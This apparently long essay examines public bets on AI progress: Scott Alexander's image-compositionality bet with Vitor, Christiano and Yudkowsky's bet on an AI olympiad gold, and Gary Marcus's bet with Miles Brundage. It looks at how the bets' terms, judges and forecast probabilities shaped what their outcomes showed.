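OpenAI had recently released DALL-E 2, a model that turns written prompts into images. Alexander tried designing stained-glass windows with it and found that it was bad at compositionality, meaning giving each object in a scene the properties and position specified in the prompt. When he requested a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid beside them, he got the right shapes and colours in the wrong arrangements.

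Alexander expected a few months of research to fix the mistakes. A commenter called Vitor thought this was naive. Vitor believed the mistakes showed that the system had no internal model of the world, and that truly solving the problem would be about as hard as building general intelligence. He offered to bet and asked for ideas on how to turn the disagreement into something they could test.

In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, Alexander explained why he accepted. Sceptics, usually the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, kept finding trivial tasks that an AI failed and concluding that they required real intelligence. Then a bigger model of the same kind would manage them. Alexander took nine prompts that OpenAI's GPT-2 had failed and tried them on a later version of GPT-3, which handled between five and seven, depending on how strictly he marked. He also tried a similar prompt alongside each, in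 case OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus's examples. He didn't think this proved Marcus wrong, because developers could fix every flaw people pointed out in a chatbot without giving it anything like human intelligence.

Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* quotes the terms he proposed. The five prompts each specified a style and a scene:

1. Stained glass: a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth.
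2. Oil painting: a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat.
3. Digital art: a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert.
4. 3D render: an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick.
5. Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball.

On 1 June 2025, they would use the best image model available, as chosen by Alexander, to generate ten images for each of these prompts. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten images was "correct in every particular". The loser would pay $100. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would settle any disagreement.

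"Every particular" sounds strict, but the rule allowed for a lot of failures, since three correct images out of fifty could be enough. Suppose each image has the same independent chance q of being correct. The model then passes any one prompt with probability

1 − (1 − q)^10

To win, Alexander needed at least one correct image out of ten for three of the five prompts. If each image independently has the same chance of being correct, he has an even chance of winning when that chance is about 6.7%. At 20%, he would win about 99% of the time. One reader concluded after the bet that Vitor had effectively predicted almost no progress in three years.

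### A victory claim after three months

In September 2022 Alexander announced that he had already won. Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* gives his scores for several models. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion passed none of the prompts. Of Google's two models, Parti passed two prompts and got a third right in its eleventh image, one past the limit of ten. Imagen passed three, by his count: the cat, the llama and the basketball.

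Imagen didn't generate images of people, so Alexander had replaced the people in his prompts with robots. In the basketball picture, he accepted a robot in a little hat as an attempt at a farmer. He was lenient because he thought using robots had made the prompt harder. He had been stricter with DALL-E 2, rejecting its farmer for standing in front of the cathedral instead of inside it.

Many readers thought he had been too generous. Surge AI, a company that employs people to rate the output of AI models, asked ten of its raters to judge each image. It reported that only the cat prompt clearly passed. Nine of the ten raters accepted the best cat picture, but they split five to five on the best llama. Some who rejected it thought the round object at the llama's rear was a globe, that the robot might be holding it, or that the robot looked more like a teenager than a child. In another picture,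 the bell was on the llama's rump instead of its tail. Nobody thought any of the robots looked like a farmer, and most of the basketballs looked orange.

Surge AI also asked people to guess the prompts from the pictures. Nobody mentioned a bell on the llama's tail, though one person saw a bell around its neck and another saw one hanging from its snout. This is a harsh test, because people leave out details when they describe a picture. But it addresses a problem with Alexander's scoring, because someone who knows there should be a bell on the tail is more likely to see one there.

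The company's article lists the stake as $3,000, which appears to be a mistake. The stake in the terms Alexander quotes is $100, and he eventually asked Vitor to pay that amount. The quotation in his September post ends just before the sentences about the stake and the judge, so readers who relied on that post wouldn't have known about either.

Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait until 2025. The written terms described a single test on a fixed date, so they supported waiting even if Imagen had passed. If an early pass had counted, every new model would have given Alexander another chance to win, while Vitor would have won only if every model failed. Those extra chances matter a great deal if an early pass depends on luck or lenient judging, but less if a model can draw the pictures reliably, since the best model in 2025 could presumably do so too.

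The terms gave Gwern the final word if the bettors disagreed, but Alexander announced the result before anyone had asked Vitor what he thought. Vitor later wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he woke up to hundreds of comments treating the bet as over and found it hard to push back. Alexander retracted the claim and apologised to what Vitor called "a bunch of famous people", but not to Vitor himself. Vitor also said he had never agreed to let robots stand in for humans, although Alexander wrote in 2025 that they both had.

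With only $100 at stake, counterparty risk was hardly a concern. But Vitor had to trust Alexander to describe the bet fairly to a much larger audience than Vitor could reach himself. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390* (July 2025), Alexander accepted the criticism and apologised, writing that this was "a real bet against a real person who deserved to be consulted".

### Eleven correct images and a loss

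Alexander's readers had also been forecasting whether an AI would win the bet by the end of 2023. To settle that question, Edwin Chen of Surge AI tested two newer models, DALL-E 3 and Midjourney. Five raters judged ten images per prompt from each model (Chen 2024, *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*). All fifty of Midjourney's images failed. DALL-E 3 passed two prompts, with nine correct images of the cat and two of the farmer, but produced no correct images for the other three.

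DALL-E 3 therefore got 11 of its 50 images right, or 22%. If every prompt had been equally hard, a model with that success rate would have won more than 99% of the time. But nine of the 11 successes were cats in top hats, and the rule required success on three different prompts, so the cat images could not make up for the missing bell. This requirement gave Vitor more protection than the 99% figure suggests.

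Two of the astronaut pictures came close. In one, the fox wore lipstick but seemed to float in front of the astronaut. In the other, the astronaut was holding the fox, but it wasn't clear that the red on its mouth was lipstick. Chen showed both pictures to people without telling them the prompt. One person thought the second fox had a cherry in its mouth, and another thought it was sticking out its tongue. If a judge had accepted either picture, DALL-E 3 would have passed its third prompt nearly seventeen months before the deadline.

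The cat prompt was also ambiguous, since grammatically either the man or the cat could be wearing the hat. Most raters thought the cat was wearing it. Alexander and Vitor could have avoided some of these arguments by listing the details to check in each picture, but someone would still have had to judge whether a ball was red enough.

### Forecasting the judge

Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether a model would win the bet in 2023 "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction". The 85 forecasters put the probability at 90%, and, according to Astral Codex Ten, traders on other prediction markets put it at 62%. Chen decided that no model had won. Some of the traders were furious with him, and one asked whether he was an "asshole".

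One miss at 90% doesn't prove much, because forecasts made at that level should fail one time in ten. But the question combined two predictions that are easy to confuse. One was about what image models would be able to do by the end of 2023. The other was about what Chen would accept. If we ignore the chance that he might pass a model that didn't deserve it,

P(win) = P(a model can draw the pictures) × P(the judge agrees, given that it can)

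To justify a 90% forecast, someone who was 95% sure the technology would succeed also had to be about 95% sure the judge would agree that it had. If they were only 70% sure the judge would agree, their forecast should have been about 67%, close to the prediction markets' figure.

Knowing about image models helps with the first probability but hardly at all with the second. For that, forecasters needed to look at how Chen had judged before. They could already read about this when the question opened in December 2022, three months after his company had rejected the llama on an even split and complained about orange basketballs. They also had to consider which models he would test, and he tested only two.

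The Metaculus question differed slightly from the actual bet, for which Alexander and Vitor had named Gwern as judge. People forgot this as Chen's rulings became better known. In December 2024 a reader tried the prompts on a newer Google model and reported the results in *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*. The reader mistook Chen for the official judge, called him "a very strict grader" and worried that he might not find the basketball red enough.

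That reader counted four passes. Alexander later scored what seem to be the same pictures and counted three, because he couldn't see any lipstick on the fox. He tried to get a ruling from Chen, couldn't reach him, and decided to wait for the deadline.

### The test in June 2025

On 1 June 2025 a reader ran the prompts through ChatGPT 4o for Alexander. Alexander gave it five out of five and noted that it had produced all the pictures on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

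| Date | Model | Grader | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | 1 |
| January 2024 | Midjourney | Chen | 0 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Chen | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | a reader | 4 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement | 5 |

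Even the last pictures needed lenient judging. Gwern was willing to call the ball red because the whole image had a yellow tint, which people allow for when they judge colours. Chen's raters might have been stricter. One reader would have failed the stained glass because the dark strips that should hold the panes together often didn't meet. But Alexander needed only three passes, so he would have won even if both pictures had failed.

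Vitor conceded but pointed out that he would have won a two-year bet. The published tests support this, since the best undisputed score by June 2024 was two. He thought that he had been too pessimistic, "but not by a lot", and that the examples had been too easy.

Neither man's original prediction was very accurate. Alexander had expected the problem to be solved within months, but by his own later scoring it took about two and a half years. Vitor had thought that solving it would take something close to general intelligence, which GPT-4o was not. The three-year deadline fell between the two forecasts, so Alexander could win despite being wrong about the speed. Vitor can still argue that the real problem remains unsolved, but only if he treats the five prompts he accepted as a poor test of it.

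### What the pictures showed about understanding

After winning, Alexander returned to the argument behind the bet. He thinks that what people call real understanding is very deep pattern-matching, and that AI keeps getting better at it. But he also reported that GPT-4o couldn't get every detail right when he asked for a fox wearing lipstick, with a red basketball under its arm, reading a newspaper with a particular headline, while a raven on its shoulder held a key. He suspected that the model was like a person trying to remember long instructions after hearing them once, but admitted that he couldn't prove it.

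Marcus, who has his own bet with Miles Brundage and has offered others to Elon Musk without an answer, replied the next day in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*. He accepts that Alexander won but objects to his claim that AI had mastered compositionality. He had thought the bet stupid from the start, because developers can train a model to handle any known set of prompts without solving the general problem. GPT-4o failed four times in a row when he asked it to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels.

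Marcus also suspected data contamination, since the prompts might have entered the training data after three years of public discussion. New prompts of similar difficulty can test this, and Astral Codex Ten reports that GPT-4o succeeds on these as well. One reader got it to draw an elephant wearing mascara in a waiting room, and Marcus himself found that it could correctly draw a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. Contamination therefore probably doesn't explain the result.

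His other objection is harder to answer. Success on short prompts with one or two odd details doesn't show whether a model has a general ability or a collection of partial ones that fail when a scene gets more complicated. Alexander's fox and Marcus's bear are compatible with either view. A better test would be whether it takes increasingly complicated scenes to make newer models fail, and Marcus suggested a bet along those lines. He predicted that ordinary people would still find such failures easily at the end of 2027.

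### A bet with secret terms

Publicity exposed the image bet's prompts to possible contamination, encouraged readers to pressure Chen, and left Vitor arguing with a crowd. Alexander avoided these problems in a later, much larger bet on whether COVID-19 had a natural origin or leaked from a laboratory. He mentioned the bet in 2024 but didn't disclose its terms until August 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446*.

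Polls of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, had leaned towards a natural origin. The bet was on whether new evidence over the next two years would shift those polls in favour of a laboratory leak. Alexander sensibly kept the terms secret to avoid biasing the result. Anyone who knew that a poll would decide such a large bet could have lobbied the forecasters, and the forecasters might have answered differently if they had known. Their opinion hardly changed, and Alexander won $250,000. Peter Miller, who bet on the same side, won a similar amount.

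Alexander admitted that his bet was at least as much about the judges as about the origin of COVID-19. He thought decisive evidence about a controversial event rarely appears four to six years afterwards, and that people rarely change their minds without it. Someone quite unsure where the virus came from could have made the same bet for those reasons, so his win is weak evidence about its origin.

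Secrecy protected the forecasters from outside pressure, but it left readers with no dated terms to compare with the outcome. They have only the winner's account, and his opponents have chosen to stay anonymous. Alexander says everyone behaved honourably. Vitor publicly corrected Alexander's version of the image bet, but the losers of this bet couldn't do the same without giving up their anonymity.

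## The Christiano–Yudkowsky bet on the mathematical olympiad

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky published their forecasts in February 2022. They staked some credibility instead of money, and Christiano calculated beforehand how much the loser would give up. Alexander's COVID bet, by contrast, had secret terms and a very large stake.

Both men work on preventing an AI catastrophe, but they disagree about how AI will become powerful. Christiano expects it to grow steadily more useful and profitable, and to change the economy visibly before anyone builds a superintelligence. He calls this a slow takeoff, even though it means AI affects the world more, and sooner. Yudkowsky found that wording disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to come further in the future. He expects the world to look fairly ordinary until some system abruptly becomes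 powerful enough to end it.

### The search for a question

These two views predict much the same thing for most years because, until something dramatic happens, both men forecast the next year largely by extending current trends. Christiano likes quantities such as revenue and investment, while Yudkowsky is more interested in what AI can do, whether or not anybody makes money from it.

In online discussions in late 2021, Christiano offered to bet on anything Yudkowsky chose. Yudkowsky answered that trends might hold or break, and that Christiano could build a record by publishing his own forecasts. Christiano replied that he wouldn't know what to do with a record without another forecast to compare it with.

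Meanwhile, Christiano and Yudkowsky were interpreting each new result after the fact. Yudkowsky described one October result as "an iota of evidence" for Christiano (Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2021). Two weeks later he suggested that EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari games, would refute Christiano's view of current AI if the claims about it were true.

Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed machine translation and whether romantic chatbots would earn $1 billion a year before self-driving cars earned $10 billion. Yudkowsky also listed events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year and the world economy doubling over a four-year period before the world ended. Christiano didn't expect programmers to earn that much either. He was willing to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly win that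 bet before 2045 unless the world was visibly about to end.

The question they bet on came up when Christiano mentioned in passing that he didn't expect much from programs that prove theorems. Yudkowsky thought he might be more optimistic than Christiano.

### The olympiad and the two forecasts

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for school students. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems worth seven points each. A gold medal usually takes five full solutions, though four are enough in some years. Researchers had already proposed an IMO Grand Challenge to build an AI that wins gold, so Christiano and Yudkowsky could borrow its conditions.

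Christiano had competed in the 2008 olympiad. He first thought the challenge was significantly more than five years away, and he put the chance of a gold by the end of 2025 below 4%. Then he read the papers from the previous ten contests and imagined how a very good theorem prover would do. He thought four were out of reach and four were difficult but possible, and he could imagine a machine managing the other two. Developers could also try again every year until they got an easy paper, so he raised his estimate to 8%.

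The bet in Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) is on whether an AI built before the 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 contest can win gold in that contest under its time limits. Yudkowsky said his probability was at least 16%, but that he would have to look into it before saying how much higher. Christiano invited him to revise the figure over the following weeks and, after emailing him, treated it as exactly 16%.

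### One bit against an eighth of a bit

Suppose a reader trusts both forecasters equally. Once the result is known, the reader can multiply each man's weight by the probability he gave to what actually happened. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio between those probabilities measures the change in bits:

if an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky gains log2(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit

if no AI does, Christiano gains log2(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits

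One bit doubles a forecaster's weight relative to the other's, while 0.13 bits raises it by about 10%. Christiano would have needed nearly eight 0.13-bit wins to make up for a single one-bit loss, which is partly why he wanted a bigger portfolio of bets.

The same thing can be done with money. Give each man $1,000, and let Yudkowsky stake about $45 on a gold against Christiano's $333. The implied probability is 12%, halfway between their beliefs. After a gold they would have $1,333 and $667, a ratio of two to one. Otherwise Christiano would have $1,045 and Yudkowsky $955, a ratio of 1.1 to one. (A reader of Christiano's post worked through a similar example in Manifold's play money.)

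Yudkowsky also thought a gold was unlikely, so the result could favour one forecast over the other only by degree. By their own estimates, Yudkowsky could expect to gain about 0.05 bits from the bet and Christiano about 0.04. Christiano would have preferred to have the forecast nearer 50%, with Yudkowsky holding the bolder view. He pointed out that Yudkowsky could earn more credit by naming a higher figure in advance. At 32%, Yudkowsky would have gained two bits from a gold and lost 0.44 without one.

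One reader thought that doubling anyone's weight would be a huge overreaction, because neither man had worked hard on the question. This reader would shift the weights by a factor of 1.05 after a gold and 1.005 otherwise. Another reader noted that the bet compared a few hours of thought by each man, when the interesting question was whose theory was right. Christiano largely agreed and moved the passage about weights to a footnote.

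He also wrote that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. The first change doubles the odds and the second slightly more than doubles them, so he treated the gold as about one bit of evidence on these questions too. To be consistent, he should also have lowered his probability of an abrupt takeoff if no AI won gold, but only to about 28%.

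### Terms clarified three years later

The two forecasts described slightly different events. The Grand Challenge required developers to release their AI as open source before the contest began. Yudkowsky called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and forecast that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano didn't care about open source either, but his forecast still required the AI to be built before the contest.

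Those extra months matter because solutions appear online within about a day of the contest. By December, a new model would probably have been trained on the problems and answers, which would raise the same doubts as the scores on Barnett's benchmarks.

The bet had no arbiter. Austin, who ran the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, would resolve it to "yes" if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, so one generous judgment was enough in an unclear case. A trader complained that the outcome would depend on whether "two random people" thought the evaluation was fair. Like the people who had bet on Edwin Chen's rulings, these traders had to forecast the judges as well as the technology. When somebody asked Yudkowsky on Manifold how likely he was to rule on an edge case, he replied that he and Christiano would probably work out the result from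 their own viewpoints.

Early in 2025 traders argued about whether a new model could win by solving the 2024 paper, provided it had never seen the problems. One thought this would settle the bet at least in spirit. Another objected that the model would not have existed before that contest. Christiano joined the discussion on the Manifold market and said he would judge only by the 2025 olympiad. He later gave a much longer list of rules, also before the contest:

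| Question | What the two men had said | Christiano's rule for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When must the AI exist? | before the contest (Christiano) or by the end of 2025 (Yudkowsky) | before 15 July 2025, with no adjustments after seeing the problems |
| Must it be open source? | the Grand Challenge required it, but neither man cared | no |
| What language may it use? | the Grand Challenge used formal proofs | formal or natural language |
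| How long may it take? | the contest's time limits | 4.5 hours for each day's problems |
| How many attempts? | not specified | many candidate proofs, but the AI must choose one to submit |
| Who grades it? | not specified | the developer may, if its conclusion looks defensible |

The rule on formal language let people translate a problem into code for the AI, but the translation couldn't contain the answer or make the problem easier for a human contestant. If an attempt took place within a week of the contest, Christiano would generally trust the developer not to have adjusted its system. If the developer of an expensive system didn't disclose its running time, he would assume it had exceeded the time limit. If the grading was uncertain, he would settle the bet at his own probability that the answers deserved a gold, so he might concede only part of it.

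Christiano would lose the bet if an AI won gold, and he wrote these rules alone, after AI had already come close to winning one. But he published them before anyone had seen the problems, and he let companies grade their own work, which made it easier for him to lose. The weakness is that he could speak only for himself, and he said it would be great if Yudkowsky explained how he would judge the result. Christiano also said he would have forecast a 10% chance of gold instead of 8% if developers could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year. With the 10% forecast, a gold would have been worth only 0.68 bits to Yudkowsky.

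Most of this ambiguity was avoidable. The rules of another Manifold market, which covered only the 2025 contest, already set a time limit, allowed formal or natural language, banned internet access and required somebody to report the result within a month.

### Gold in July 2025

OpenAI announced a gold-level result on 19 July 2025, and Google DeepMind announced one two days later. Each system solved the first five problems but not the sixth, scoring 35 points out of 42, the threshold for gold. OpenAI's announcement, which Willison reproduced on his weblog, described its system as an experimental research model that the company wouldn't release for months.

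OpenAI said that its model worked within the contest's time limits, without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former medallists graded the proofs for the company. The olympiad's own graders marked Google's proofs, so the bet didn't depend only on OpenAI's account.

The mathematician Terence Tao warned that such results are hard to compare when companies choose their own test conditions. With extra time, rewritten questions or a choice among several attempts, a team of students who might miss bronze could reliably win gold medals. Christiano's rules dealt with extra time and rewritten questions. They let an AI choose among its own attempts, but Christiano had decided this before the contest and said so.

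One reader thought at first that OpenAI's announcement didn't yet meet the standards of the bet, though prediction-market traders raised the probability to 93%. According to a later comment on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano then confirmed the result and the market resolved to "yes". Christiano owed Yudkowsky no money after conceding.

People who bet real money on an AI gold in 2025 may have fared differently. The market *ai wins math olympiad in 2025* drew about $1 million in trades. It would pay out on "yes" only if the IMO Grand Challenge or another named competition, the AIMO prize, showed that an AI had won. "No" later traded at 99.9 cents on the dollar, presumably because neither had done so. People who bet "yes" could have been right about AI's mathematical ability and still lost, because the payout depended on what those two organisations certified.

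### The hardest problem

Christiano's other forecast did better. He gave only 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem in any of the four contests, and he fixed a rule in 2022 for choosing it. The hardest problem would be number 6, unless number 6 was geometry, or number 3 was combinatorics and number 6 was algebra. In those cases it would be number 3. (Combinatorics deals with counting and arranging things, and Christiano thought its problems were especially hard for machines because they often need an improvised idea.)

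The exception for algebra mattered in 2024. That July, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. They solved number 6, a hard algebra problem about functions, but Christiano's rule selected number 3 because it was combinatorics, and they didn't solve that one. If he had simply named number 6, he would have had to argue about the time limit, because the programs took up to three days on some problems.

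In 2025 number 3 was number theory and number 6 was combinatorics. The rule therefore selected number 6, which neither company's system solved.

In 2022, readers disagreed about whether this forecast was sensible. One thought an AI was more likely to solve the hardest problem than to win gold, because the organisers choose problems that are hard for people and may not notice that a computer could solve one almost mechanically. Christiano accepted much of this. He thought there might be a 10% chance that such a problem would come up in one of the four years, and a 50% chance that an AI would then solve it. Together these give 5%, already more than his published 4%.

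A former silver medallist who had served on the jury of a similar contest argued the opposite. He said a program built for geometry and certain kinds of equation might score 35 points on the 2015 olympiad paper without being close to solving problem 6, which was combinatorics. In 2025, AI systems got that score and failed on that kind of problem, though they were language models rather than the specialised program he had in mind.

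Yudkowsky never gave a probability for the hardest problem, so Christiano can't claim any bits from him for being right about it. If Yudkowsky had said 8%, Christiano would have gained only 0.06 bits.

### What the gold showed about progress

The 2025 paper was an unusually poor test of how good AI had become. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) compares the problems using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team:

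| Problem | Subject | Difficulty | Solved by both systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | combinatorics and geometry | 5 | yes |
| 2 | geometry | 20 | yes |
| 3 | number theory | 25 | yes |
| 4 | number theory | 15 | yes |
| 5 | algebra | 15 | yes |
| 6 | combinatorics | 50 | no |

An olympiad usually has two hard problems, but the 2025 olympiad had one extremely hard problem and none with a difficulty rating between 25 and 50. AI could already solve problems in that range. The hardest problem AlphaProof solved in 2024 was rated 40, and by May 2025 a Google model had solved a problem rated 30 from the American olympiad. The gold therefore showed only that the limit of the new systems' ability lay somewhere between medium and extremely hard problems, which was no surprise.

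Epoch AI also looked at the proofs. On the third problem, the obvious approach works, and both systems took it. On the first, a person can see at a glance that removing one line leaves a smaller version of the same triangle, but the models needed paragraphs of algebra to prove it. On the sixth, neither system found the right final answer. The advance was in reliability, since each system had a single submission and produced five complete proofs without a logical gap.

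This makes the gold less informative about progress, but it doesn't weaken Yudkowsky's claim to have won. Both men knew that exam papers vary in difficulty, and Christiano had allowed for an easy year when he raised his forecast to 8%. Christiano's explanation of his error also has little to do with luck. In his comments on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he said that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He also thought that people tend to overestimate the difficulty of tasks in their own field, and that Yudkowsky had picked the forecast he most disagreed with. If two people compare dozens of forecasts and bet on the widest gap, they are quite likely to find one where one of them has made a careless estimate.

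Christiano had expected that if an AI did win, it would probably be a more traditional theorem prover that was given an easy set of problems. He thought a language model was very unlikely to solve hard combinatorics problems. He was wrong about the kind of system, since a language model won in 2025, but it did miss a hard combinatorics problem, as he had expected.

The result is less clear as evidence about whether AI progress is gradual or abrupt. Christiano wrote in 2022 that the bet mainly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. His argument for gradual progress applies best to crowded, profitable fields, where many companies are looking for every improvement. Theorem proving had attracted little investment, so a sudden jump there wouldn't contradict his argument. The field also had hardly any trend to extend. He still thought a gold medal would be some evidence for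 an abrupt takeoff, but less if the AI won in only some years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, which is what happened.

The result is better evidence about how soon AI will arrive than about whether it will improve smoothly, because AI can arrive quickly and still improve smoothly. After the result, one reader wrote that people had confused the two questions because Christiano seemed to believe in both long timelines and a smooth takeoff. The result is also better evidence about Yudkowsky's more general claim that the future is hard to predict. He argued in 2021 that people can rarely rule out an AI achievement more than about two years ahead, and the gold medal came less than four years after Christiano had called it significantly more than five years away.

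The results leading up to the gold medal can support either side. The best AI score rose from 28 points in 2024 to 35 in 2025, which looks gradual. But the two years' systems worked very differently, and the leading language models scored under 5% on the American olympiad in March 2025, which makes a gold in July look like a jump. Epoch AI disagrees that it was a jump, because its analyst had already seen most of the necessary skills in the models that failed in March. Forecasts for the intermediate steps might have helped settle this. Christiano gave a rough 20% chance of a bronze or silver medal and invited Yudkowsky to add his own estimate, but there is no sign that he did.

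## Gary Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage and his unanswered offers to Elon Musk

Christiano and Yudkowsky spent part of 2021 looking for a question to bet on, whereas Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who thought Alexander's image bet was stupid, usually picks a forecast he disbelieves, names a sum and challenges the forecaster in public. His favourite target is Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and has never replied. At the end of 2024, Marcus agreed a bet with Miles Brundage, on terms that require much more of AI than those he first offered Musk.

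### Offers in 2022, 2024 and 2026

Marcus made his first offer at the end of May 2022, after Musk wrote on Twitter that AGI would most likely exist by 2029. He drafted a $100,000 bet based on five tasks he had worked out with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. To count as AGI, AI would have to manage at least three:

- Watch films and explain who the characters are and what drives them.
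- Read novels and answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
- Work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.
- Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, without gluing together existing libraries.
- Turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that software can check.

The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, and other experts brought the pool to $500,000 (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*). Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet alongside the one between Kapor and Kurzweil.

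The later offers followed the same pattern. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year", and Marcus offered to bet $1 million against it. Marcus's open letter to Musk, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, added that the investor Damion Hankejh had immediately proposed raising the sum to $10 million. On 31 August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus says in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) that he offered another $1 million.

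| Year | Musk's forecast | Sum offered | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AGI most likely by 2029 | $100,000, later $500,000 | three of five tasks |
| 2024 | AI smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025 | $1 million, later $10 million | none in the open letter |
| 2026 | AI superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027 | $1 million | none with the announcement |

The terms got vaguer as the sums grew. If Musk had accepted in 2024, he and Marcus would still have had to agree on how to tell whether an AI was smarter than any one human, which is the hard part of making a bet. When Marcus complained about Musk's silence in 2026, Musk had made his prediction only two days earlier, so the silence meant little.

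Marcus accuses Musk of quietly moving the date back from 2025 to 2027. That is true of the last two forecasts, though in 2022 Musk's date was 2029, so his dates have moved in both directions. (The three claims also differ, which makes them hard to compare.)

It now looks like Musk should have taken the 2022 offer. In January 2025, a question listed as related to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* stood at 96% that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements would happen before 2030. At that probability, an even $500,000 bet would have had an expected value of $460,000 for Musk.

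### The bet with Brundage at ten to one

Miles Brundage is an AI policy researcher who left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which he and Marcus published on 30 December 2024, sets out their bet on ten tasks. If AI systems can perform at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

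Brundage is betting that AI will manage eight tasks, so the implied probability is 20,000 / (20,000 + 2,000), or 90.9%. He should expect to lose money unless he is at least 91% confident, while Marcus needs only a little more than a 9% chance that AI will fall short.

Marcus and Brundage added a note explaining that the odds reflect Brundage's confidence and shouldn't be read as a sign that Marcus lacks it. At ten to one, Marcus would expect to gain even if he thought AI had an 85% chance of succeeding, and he would expect to gain more if he thought it had none. He had no reason to ask for less than he was offered, just as Remmelt had no reason to offer better odds than he needed to.

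The bet therefore reveals much more about Brundage, whose position looked brave to outsiders. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus gave him a 17% chance of winning. If they were right, his expected loss was $16,260.

### Three tasks that decide the bet

Marcus and Brundage took the tasks from two lists that Marcus had proposed in earlier essays. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking, because they didn't want the result to depend on hardware and Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

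| Level | Task | The demanding part |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film | know when to laugh, and summarise the film without spoilers or inventions |
| Ordinary adult | Understand a new novel | answer reliably about things the text only implies |
| Ordinary adult | Write short biographies and obituaries | match the length and quality of *New York Times* obituaries, with no obvious fabrications |
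| Ordinary adult | Learn a new video game | master the basics of almost any game within minutes or hours |
| Expert | Write persuasive legal briefs | invent no cases |
| Expert | Write over 10,000 lines of code | leave no bugs, even when the client isn't a programmer |
| The very best people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books | both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement |
| The very best people | Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | little or no human involvement |
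| The very best people | Make Nobel-calibre discoveries | they must shift a paradigm, with little or no human involvement |
| The very best people | Convert proofs into checkable form | works on proofs from across mathematics |

AI has to complete eight of these tasks, and only seven fall outside the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks. It therefore has to succeed at one of those three even if it completes the other seven. If it fails one of the seven, it needs two of the three. If it fails two, it needs all three, and a third failure loses the bet.

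Suppose the other seven were certain, and the three top tasks were independent and equally likely. Each would need a chance of about 55% for Brundage to reach his 91%, since

1 − (1 − 0.55)^3 ≈ 0.91

If each of the seven had a 97% chance instead, the three would each need a chance of about 66%. The three are probably not independent, because an AI that can't write a great novel is unlikely to write a great screenplay. That makes all three more likely to fail together, so Brundage has to be even more confident.

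A reader of the announcement told Marcus that he had probably got a good deal. The reader expected AI to be much smarter than the average person by 2027, but thought these three tasks verged on superintelligence. That seems right, so Marcus could win even if AI did nearly everything most people would expect of AGI. His 2022 terms required only three of five tasks, none of which called for prizewinning work. Marcus and Brundage agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence, but they don't claim that only seven would be strong evidence against it.

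### The judges and the cost limit

Marcus and Brundage must agree on a panel of judges to decide the result. The judges may consult anyone they like, take months to decide, and consider how general the successful systems are. The bet doesn't allow ten completely separate systems, but it allows some tailoring, on the grounds that people also need to see a few films before they write a good one.

Alexander and Vitor had named a single judge before their bet began. Marcus and Brundage agreed on the odds before choosing their judges, so neither knew how strict the panel would be. This uncertainty matters more for Brundage, because if there is a 95% chance that the judges will recognise a success, he has to be about 96% sure that the technology will succeed to be 91% sure of winning. The terms don't cover what happens if the two can't agree on a panel, whereas Kapor and Kurzweil let the Long Now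 Foundation fill an empty seat on theirs.

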